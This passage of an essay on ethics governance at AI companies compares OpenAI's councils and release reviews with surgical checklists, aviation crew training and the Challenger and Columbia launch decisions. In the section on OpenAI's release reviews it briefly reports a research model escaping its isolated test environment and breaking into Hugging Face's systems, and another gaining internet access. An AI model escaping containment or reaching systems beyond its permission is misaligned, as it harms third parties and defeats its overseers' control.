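Meanwhile, OpenAI has done more to separate teenagers from adults. In August it began to introduce a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and it tries to enrol young users automatically, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. By October, a watchdog group had found that some of the teen version's safeguards did not work as intended and had judged the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).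 The group did not need OpenAI's invitation to test the product, and it could publish what it found.

The council has had more visible influence on how OpenAI builds features it already wants. Members helped the company choose which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also worked with them on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. This advice is useful, since a badly worded alert about a suicidal child could do real damage, but a company can take it without giving up any users.

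### The only ethicist in the building

Appointing an ethicist can make diffusion of responsibility worse. An engineer who notices that a companion app's message upsets people may leave the problem to the ethicist, who covers a dozen other teams and has never seen the message.

OpenAI, a company with thousands of employees, had one dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, who joined in August 2025 from Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. She left in July 2026, and the company had no plans to replace her directly, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). Her work covered model development, people's interactions with AI and machine consciousness. No public account shows whether she took part in the decisions on adult mode.

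A spokesperson said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", according to *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, a Financial Times article republished by Female Invest. OpenAI also reorganised its safety work that summer, saying that safety needed a more direct role in decisions about launches (Kanchwala, 2026, *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*). Sharing responsibility for ethics is reasonable, but it can easily lead to nobody doing the work, as the experiment with teams of AI agents suggested.

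A company can avoid both problems by dividing the work. The ethicist would be responsible for looking for harm and reporting it, and the product manager for what the team does about the report. A manager who launched the companion app's message against the ethicist's advice would have to sign a written explanation, and could no longer defend the decision by saying that ethics had reviewed it.

### Lending the product a good name

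An ethicist or council can also make a product look safer than it is. Parents who read that psychologists advise OpenAI may trust ChatGPT with a lonely child, without knowing what they advised or whether the company followed the advice. Inside the company, the ethicist's presence might serve as moral credentials, making employees feel freer to act unethically. The evidence for that effect is weak, but outsiders can be misled even if it doesn't occur.

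Meta employed a chief ethicist in 2023, when some of its staff were complaining to each other about teenagers' feeds. Parents could therefore learn very little about the feeds from her job title. She may still have disapproved of the feeds or had some effect on them, since nobody knows what Meta's products would have been like without her.

Advisers may also go to work for the company. Sara Johansen, one of the original members of OpenAI's council, had become the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may well have more influence in that job than a council member has. But the company loses an independent critic when it gains an experienced employee this way, and other advisers who want such a job have a reason to be agreeable.

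Advisers can resign and withdraw the credibility they lend a company, as happened at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns. In 2022 its AI ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project within days of announcing it. The threat of resignation works best when the adviser is well known and the dispute is easy to explain. Advisers can carry it out only once, and they then have no say in later decisions.

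Publishing the advice would be less drastic. A council could agree to serve only if it may state publicly, say three months after a launch, what it recommended and whether the company followed it. The delay would protect trade secrets and let members speak frankly in the meantime. Some companies would refuse, and others would consult the council only on easy questions, so members would also need the right to choose some of the subjects. Without such terms, advisers should assume that the public will hear about their appointment but not their advice.

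## Checklists, speaking up and the authority to stop a launch

OpenAI's outside council could object to adult mode but couldn't stop it, and most employees have even less influence. Surgery, aviation and spaceflight have had the same problem, with lives at stake. Surgeons adopted checklists, airlines trained crews to speak up, and NASA gave people outside a project some authority over whether it flies. Researchers have studied these remedies far more closely than anything AI companies have tried.

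### How the surgical checklist works

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team in the operating theatre goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation, the place to cut and any allergies. Just before the first cut, everyone stops and gives their name and role. The surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose, and the team confirms that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges.

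The surgical checklist is meant to catch steps that a tired team might skip, and its designers also wanted people in the operating room to talk to each other. A nurse who has already introduced herself may find it easier to speak up when the surgeon is about to remove the wrong kidney.

### The eight-hospital study and the Ontario study

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for one group of patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for a different group.

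Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied surgical checklists across almost all of Ontario in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Ontario's health ministry had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. The researchers compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those in the three months after.

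| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario, 101 hospitals (2014) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not significant) |
| Use of the checklist | Patients who got all six tracked safety steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

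Deaths in Ontario fell from about 770 to about 700. If the checklist had halved them, they would have fallen to about 370. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the Ontario data rule out a halving but not a modest benefit. The two studies' results are also closer than their headline figures suggest. In the four hospitals in rich countries, Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance, though complications there fell by nearly a third.

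Ontario's staff may have ticked boxes for steps they didn't carry out. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety specialist who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted the hospitals' figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Haynes and colleagues tracked whether staff carried out the six steps and found that, even with the checklist, staff missed at least one for more than four in ten patients, so a hospital that reports 99% compliance is probably measuring something easier to achieve.

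The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, the hospitals had agreed to take part, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. The benefit appeared whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is weak evidence against this last effect, since staff knew about the study either way.

The two sides argued their cases in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* by David Urbach, Justin Dimick and colleagues. Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario researchers had looked only three months after the checklist arrived. This objection is weak, because Haynes and Gawande's own study began counting in the first week. They had a better argument from Scotland, where a programme that carefully supported hospitals in using the checklist coincided with a 39% fall in surgical deaths.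 Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such change. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a long programme of coaching and team training, but not in the state as a whole. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many other ways. The only randomised trial they could cite took place in just two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and it left out patients whose teams had not used the checklist as planned.

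Later reviews haven't settled whether surgical checklists reduce deaths. In 2018, Tom Abbott and colleagues pooled 11 studies of more than 450,000 patients and found that the odds of death were about a quarter lower with a checklist, but results varied widely and most of the studies were observational. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 assessment of such pooled analyses, started with 28 publications and appraised three. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, note that acceptance remains limited in developing countries. Those countries may have the most to gain, since the death rate in the poorer hospitals of the 2009 study fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

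A checklist probably helps somewhat when a team wants to use it and has practised, but very little when the team uses it because a ministry demands a figure. Nobody has separated the effect of the list from the effect of the effort to introduce it.

### A checklist for an AI launch

In 2020, Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI, meaning whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. Several organisations had already published AI ethics checklists without consulting the people who would use them. The practitioners said that a checklist could turn occasional, informal efforts into a regular process. It could also help employees who already cared about fairness by letting them point to a company requirement and not just their own opinion. But they worried that teams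 under pressure to ship would reduce it to box-ticking. The study did not test whether the checklist made products fairer.

Box-ticking is a bigger danger for AI than for surgery, because a sponge count is right or wrong, while a team can answer yes to "Have we considered vulnerable users?" after considering them for ten seconds. A useful checklist item requires something that a person either has or doesn't have. For the hypothetical companion app's good-night message, the team might go through a list like this aloud.

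| When | Question | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the A/B test | "How large a rise in distress could this test miss?" | The analyst who chose the sample size |
| Before the launch decision | "What did you find in the 50 late-night conversations?" | The person who read them |
| Before the launch decision | "Would you ship this?" | Everyone, starting with the most junior |
| A week after launch | "How many people asked us to stop the messages?" | The support lead |

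The first question would address the statistical mistake of treating "no significant change" as "no harm". It might also counter ethical fading, since someone has to mention distress before anyone sees the return rate. The checklist can't help much if the growth manager hears the answers and launches anyway.

### Speaking up in the cockpit

In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but never forcefully enough to change his plan. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people, including the flight engineer.

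The accident investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews and crews to assert themselves. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a training course in 1981. Such courses, which became known as crew resource management (CRM), teach crews to divide work, check one another's assumptions and challenge a superior in steps. A first officer might address the captain by name, express concern, state the problem, propose a solution and ask whether the captain agrees. Captains learn to treat such challenges as part of the job rather than as insults.

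Hospitals adapted the idea, most widely in TeamSTEPPS, a programme that American government agencies released in 2006. It teaches staff three phrases of increasing force: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". It also teaches them to repeat a concern that gets no response and then take it to someone more senior.

There is good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training changes how airline crews behave, but little that it prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of CRM in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or on flights. They could not establish that it made flying safer. It is hard to see how anyone could, because fatal airline crashes are so rare and aircraft and air traffic control have improved so much since 1981.

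Bad outcomes are more common in hospitals, so trials there can provide more evidence. In a trial reported in 2007, Peter Nielsen and colleagues randomly assigned 15 American hospitals to train their maternity staff in teamwork or to carry on as before. Trained teams took 21 minutes to begin an emergency caesarean after deciding on one, compared with 33 minutes for the others. But the share of births with a bad outcome for mother or baby did not differ significantly (8.3% with training and 7.2% without). In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported a more hopeful result from American veterans' hospitals. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals whose staff had taken team training, and by 7% in 34 hospitals still waiting for it. However, the researchers didn't choose the order at random, and the programme also included briefings with checklists, so training in speaking up may not explain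 the larger fall.

In a smaller experiment, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave some of 71 practising anaesthetists a workshop on how to challenge a colleague, then put all 71 in simulated operations where someone was about to do something doubtful. Those who had taken the workshop spoke up no more often than those who hadn't. Knowing what to say evidently isn't enough, which fits research findings that employees stay silent out of fear and resignation.

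An agreed vocabulary could still help an AI company by making warnings harder to misunderstand. It might have helped OpenAI's testers in April 2025. If everyone at OpenAI had understood "This is a safety issue" to mean, for example, that the speaker thought users could come to serious harm, it would have been hard to mistake for a remark about tone. The company could also have tracked how often people said it and what happened next.

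A challenge works differently in a cockpit, because the captain would die in the same crash as the first officer and usually only needs to be told about the fuel. The growth manager at the companion-app company already knows that the message keeps people awake, and would hear even a well-phrased concern as a request to miss a target.

### The night before Challenger

Airlines commonly go further than training and give each pilot stop authority, meaning that either can call off a landing and the other has to comply. They can argue about it afterwards. The engineers who tried to prevent the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had no comparable authority.

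Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. On 27 January 1986, the forecast led Thiokol's engineers to expect the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at the next morning's launch in Florida. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints. That evening, in a telephone conference with NASA, they recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

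NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He and his colleagues wanted data showing that cold caused the damage. The worst leak of hot gas had occurred during the 53°F launch, but another had occurred during a launch at 75°F, and the engineers couldn't say at what temperature a seal would fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told investigators that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when such reviews normally required people to prove it safe.

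Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes off the line, which became about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and gave up when they saw it was having no effect. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without asking the engineers to vote. When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended launching.

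NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

The engineers had better evidence than they showed. They presented the flights on which the rings had suffered damage, and these alone revealed no clear link with temperature. Adding the undamaged flights changes the picture. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, heat or gas had damaged the main joints' O-rings on seven. All four flights below 65°F were among the seven, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the damaged seven is

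(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 − 1)(22)(21)(20) = 840 ÷ 212,520,

or about 1 in 250. That still would not have proved that the seals would fail at 29°F, which was far colder than any previous launch. It would have made the demand for proof much harder to defend. A product team can make the same mistake by studying only the conversations that users complained about.

### Normalised deviance or wrongdoing

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find managers who had broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. She traced the decision to the first damaged O-rings, years earlier. The design wasn't supposed to allow any damage, so the first case alarmed engineers. They analysed it, found a margin of safety and recommended flying again. The shuttle returned safely, so the next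 case looked less alarming, and engineers later accepted somewhat worse damage by the same reasoning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, people at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had been officially recording O-ring damage as an acceptable risk for years, and the engineers who feared a launch couldn't support their fears with the technical evidence NASA usually required.

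In the rival account, the managers were to blame. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", against the views of its engineers. Boisjoly and McDonald blamed managers for the rest of their lives, with reason. Thiokol wanted to keep its contract with NASA, and a manager who tells an engineer to change hats presumably knows what he would decide as an engineer.

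Vaughan explains the years before the conference better than the conference itself. Her account shows why competent engineers, including some who objected at the end, kept approving flights with damaged seals. Those approvals resemble the slippery slope in ethical fading, except that people recorded and discussed the deviation at every step. On the last night, however, the engineers recognized the danger and named it, and people with more power overruled them. The managers may have sincerely believed the engineers were wrong, but they made that belief easier to hold by requiring proof that the launch was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe.

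An AI company could go through both stages. Over several releases, a team might come to regard a certain number of worrying conversations as normal because nothing terrible seemed to follow. Then, when someone objects, a manager might ask them for proof. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 was uncomfortably similar to the telephone conference, because the people who wanted to launch did not have to show that the model was safe for someone in a crisis.

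### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

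The investigators found that engineers had again been expected to show that the situation was unsafe, and that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money despite the reforms after Challenger. They called for an independent technical authority with its own budget and the sole power to excuse a project from a technical requirement. NASA created one but soon reorganised it. It also set up a separate centre of engineers to examine difficult problems, and a formal way for staff to record a dissent and take it to a higher level.

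In 2006, under the new arrangements, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the remaining risk from foam. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, and Discovery returned safely. Their objections had reached the head of the agency, unlike the engineers' objections in 1986, but they could not stop the launch. The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, any more than the earlier flights with damaged O-rings showed that the joints were sound.

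NASA was more cautious in 2024, when it brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts, although Boeing was confident it could carry them. But in February 2026, NASA published an investigation that criticised leadership and decision-making on the same mission. The reforms after Columbia have therefore lasted in part, since NASA still has people with the standing to object but has not consistently listened to them.

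### Release reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI now has reviews that resemble NASA's in some ways, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. That July, a research model had escaped from its isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development").

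OpenAI's models move from research to staff use to public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

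OpenAI's advisory group doesn't clearly have the authority to stop a launch. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* says that the group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. NASA's chief engineer was in roughly the same position in 2006.

Still, OpenAI did halt training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and did not resume until 1 October. It has also begun to place the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Boisjoly thought it should be. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues certain kinds of training. The paper described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as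 a goal OpenAI is still working towards.

These reviews mainly cover dangers other than engagement. 日本時事新聞 describes misuse through cyberattacks, biological weapons and the copying of models, as well as models that act against their developers' intentions. In a governance framework published in May, OpenAI (2026) lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The European code of practice that the framework addresses uses "harmful manipulation" for attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters one lonely person into staying online would fit that use poorly, though harmful manipulation sounds like the closest risk on the list.

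OpenAI does test for some of the relevant harm elsewhere. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced measures of emotional reliance and of how the model handles mental health. Its safety report for a more recent release, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes two sets of mental health tests, one of which uses simulated users who try to draw out bad answers, and separate tests for users under 18. A version as flattering as the one of April 2025 would now be less likely to pass. However, such tests mostly examine what the model says to a person in distress. They don't examine why the person came back, which may depend on a notification, a memory feature or a growth target. A review that begins when a new model moves to the next stage may never cover a new notification.

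On 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* how cyber risk was affecting the pace of its work, and disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. The same day, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, promising to alert parents to dangerous chats. But Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections got worse in the new mode, and that no alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. If someone inside OpenAI had the authority to hold the launch until the alerts worked, that person either didn't know about the problem or didn't use that authority.

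A company might fear that such authority would bring releases to a standstill. The earlier illustration of testers' warnings gives a rough idea of the delay. Of 100 updates, testers objected to 28, including all 4 that were seriously harmful. If each objection held an update back for two weeks of further tests, the delays would total 56 weeks, or 14 weeks for each seriously harmful update examined more closely. That seems acceptable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and many of the delays would overlap. Testers would also have to reserve their objections for cases they thought serious, because managers would soon take the power away from someone who used it every week.

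### When the harm brings in money

Checklists and crew resource management (CRM) help people do what they already want to do. A surgeon gains nothing from leaving a sponge inside a patient, and a pilot who runs out of fuel risks dying in the crash. Even NASA and Thiokol, which had strong reasons to launch on time, gained nothing from the Challenger explosion. At an engagement-driven company, however, conduct that harms some users can also bring in revenue.

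The contrast with medicine isn't perfect. In 2013, Sunil Eappen and colleagues, including Gawande, found that one American hospital system earned about $39,000 more from a privately insured surgical patient who had a complication than from one who didn't, because it could bill for the extra care. But nobody in the operating theatre has a target for complications, whereas the growth staff at the companion-app company have a target for returning users and see the number every morning.

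When a surgical team finds that nobody has given the antibiotics, it waits a few minutes, gives them and operates, and the patient, surgeon and hospital all still get what they wanted. But when a product team finds that its message works by making people feel guilty, two more weeks of testing will only confirm it. The team then has to give up some of the gain in engagement for good, and each week the growth staff can reopen the question with a slightly less bad version. Whoever has the authority to stop an engagement feature therefore needs authority over its goal as well as its launch, and their bonus can't depend on daily users.

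## Ethics codes, training, incentives and liability

A company may stop basing one reviewer's bonus on the number of daily users but still pay everyone else to increase that number. It can try to make its engineers more resistant to this pressure through codes of ethics and training, or it can reduce the pressure by changing what it pays and punishes people for. Courts and legislatures can also increase the penalties for doing harm.

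### The ACM code experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether seeing the code changed the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and said what they would do in 11 situations, many based on questions programmers had posted online. About half saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text, while the rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the situations.

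In a situation resembling the Volkswagen scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics said they would write software to cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it. Yet all but five of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, two groups of about 50 can reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more in a choice that would otherwise split people evenly. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the same option, compared with 50% of the others, but the gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the 11 questions tested. The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the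 experiment shows only that the code added little to a vaguer appeal. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards said they would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. The researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, a company could easily test the idea by giving some teams a written principle and others an account of a real user harmed by a similar product.

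### Reminders and signatures

If the moral side of a decision has faded from view, a reminder should bring it back. An experiment that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008 seemed to show this. Students solved number puzzles and could cheat by overstating how many they had solved. Those who had first tried to list the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77 puzzles on average, compared with 4.22 for those who had first tried to list ten books they had read at school.

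Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in 25 laboratories, in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than the others. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, far from the original reduction of 1.45 puzzles. In 2024 the journal attached an expression of concern to the 2008 paper because of doubts about whether its results replicate (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*).

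A 2012 paper by Gino, Bazerman, Mazar, Ariely and a fifth author, since retracted, reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Governments tried this on real forms. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), written by the same five and two colleagues, reported no effect in six studies with 5,794 people. The team also re-examined the 2012 paper's field study of car insurance customers. Before anyone signed, the cars in one group had covered about 15,000 more miles on average than those in the other, which shouldn't happen if the company had assigned customers at random. According to Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, someone fabricated the insurance data, but it isn't known who.

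These failures count against the general claim that thinking about morality makes people honest. They are weaker evidence against ethical fading, because someone who overstates a puzzle score for money presumably knows it is cheating. The Ten Commandments also contain no information about the puzzles, whereas telling a launch meeting that the last version kept some users awake until 4 a.m. would give people a fact relevant to their decision. Nobody has tested that.

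Promises have done better than reminders. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing an online game in which they could gain by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so a company that writes its own oath should test it. The oath, like a company's public promises, also has to be specific enough that people can tell when it has been broken.

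### What ethics training changes

Training lasts longer than a reminder and can teach people how to reason about a problem. Gulseren and Turner (2019), in *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, summarised the meta-analyses. The largest on business ethics pooled 83 studies and found an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations on "behavioural" outcomes and 0.16 on attitudes. But the behavioural outcomes included tests of moral reasoning and decisions about written cases, so a person could improve on them without behaving differently at work. In another meta-analysis, training that focused on compliance had an effect of 0.12. In a third, on science courses, the effect was 0.61 when the instructor was also an author of the evaluation and 0.29 otherwise.

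The same gap between knowledge and conduct appears in courses on research integrity, which teach scientists not to fake or distort results. Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024), in *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, reviewed 86 publications. Thirty-six claimed that teaching improves awareness of ethical problems, and only two claimed that it can't. Thirteen claimed that it improves conduct, and eight claimed that it can't. Most evaluations relied on surveys, and people judge their own honesty poorly. In one survey that Crean and colleagues describe, 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, but 73% admitted they had recently lied or cheated. A meta-analysis of 30 studies, *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, likewise concludes that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately.

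Workplace studies have the same weakness. *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026) reviews 41 of them and finds mostly positive results, but criticises researchers for focusing on how trainees think and on outcomes that are convenient to measure.

The best evidence that teaching can change conduct comes from finance. In 2010 the qualifying exam for American investment advisers was changed to cover less on rules and ethics and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers at the same employer, in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The researchers think the exam affected advisers' sense of what is acceptable as well as their knowledge of the rules.

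An AI company can't easily reproduce those conditions. Investment advisers must qualify to practise, while software engineers need no licence and have none to lose, as Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) point out in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that ethical principles for AI need the force of law. The rules for advisers also forbid specific acts, such as misleading a client, whereas the engineer who writes the good-night message may break no rule that an exam could cover. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) argue that AI guidelines have little effect on practice because their language is abstract, and they built a more concrete tool. They surveyed 40 self-driving car companies about it, but only nine replied, too few to show whether it helps.

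### Training against excuses

General ethics courses don't usually deal with moral disengagement. McNamara and colleagues cite an earlier study in which codes of conduct had little effect on whether computing staff misused their employers' systems, while a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. If that is right, training should address this tendency.

Sports researchers have tested whether training can reduce moral disengagement about doping. A young athlete who takes a banned drug can say that everyone does it or that the coach insisted, much as an engineer can point to competitors or a manager. In *Answering the call for values-based anti-doping education*, elite adolescent athletes in Germany and Austria took a course built around values. Their moral disengagement fell 0.43 standard deviations more than a comparison group's, and they expected to feel guiltier about doping. The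 fall in disengagement was still present three to four months later. Athletes who took a course that only gave information did no better than the comparison group.

Results from other trials are less clear. *I Am on Top!* tested a programme in sports high schools. Moral disengagement fell from 1.77 to 1.61 among students who took part and from 1.64 to 1.57 among those who didn't, and the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance. *I RUN CLEAN Project* reports that moral disengagement fell among both amateur athletes and their coaches. The coaches' result is of some interest to companies, since it is harder for athletes to excuse themselves by blaming the coach if the coach won't accept the excuse.

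All three trials used a questionnaire to measure agreement with excuses. Athletes who have taken a course on why the excuses are bad know which answers the researchers hope for, so a lower score doesn't show that fewer of them took drugs. No trial of this kind appears to have involved a product team.

### Targets, guardrails and bonuses

Companies already steer product teams closely, using methods such as launch targets. A launch target gives a team a number to reach by a date, and the team judges each proposed launch by how far it moves that number. In 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 figure. It reached the goal in October 2016, and the investor John Doerr presents this as a success in *Measure What Matters* (2018). Such a goal gives engineers a reason to favour videos that keep people watching, even if nobody orders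 them to.

Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at Airbnb, wrote in 2021 that the company's guardrail system checks experiments for damage to important metrics outside the team's own goal. It flagged about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, about 20 of those launched anyway and five did not. The system mostly protects the company from teams that help one part of the business at the expense of another, but the same method could protect users.

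The wording of a guardrail matters a lot for rare harms. A company could block a launch if the test shows a significant rise in harm, or block it unless the test rules out a rise of a given size. The table shows how often each rule would let a version through if, as before, 0.07% of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania and the company wants to avoid a 30% increase.

| Rule | Users per version | Equally safe version ships | Version that raises harm by 30% ships |
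| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block if harm rises significantly | 40,000 | 97% | 82% |
| Block unless a 30% rise is ruled out | 40,000 | 30% | 5% |
| Block if harm rises significantly | 200,000 | 97% | 35% |
| Block unless a 30% rise is ruled out | 200,000 | 81% | 5% |

A team that wants to launch does best with a small test under the first rule, but the second gives it a reason to run a bigger one, because a small test would also block most safe versions. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, as the Challenger engineers thought NASA should have done. Airbnb's system has a similar effect because it requires an experiment to have enough users to detect the damage in question.

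Bonuses tie these numbers to pay. Typically, a company sets a target bonus and multiplies it by a score for the company's results and another for the employee's. In February 2019, Facebook changed its company score, which had counted things such as user growth. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that it would now reflect progress on the social problems facing the internet. Executives still judged that progress, and the complaints by Meta employees in 2023 about feeds tuned for engagement suggest that the change did not extend to teams' own targets.

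Suppose a growth manager at the companion-app company has a target bonus of $40,000, which rises to $50,000 if enough users return. If the company deducts 5% for an increase in complaints, the manager loses $2,500 but is still $7,500 better off for sending the good-night message. Such a small deduction may even make things worse, as the small fine did in Tenbrunsel and Messick's pollution experiment. The company could instead exclude from the bonus count any user brought back by a feature that failed its guardrail. The manager would then gain nothing from such a feature and would have no deduction to weigh against the bonus.

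### Whether changed pay changes conduct

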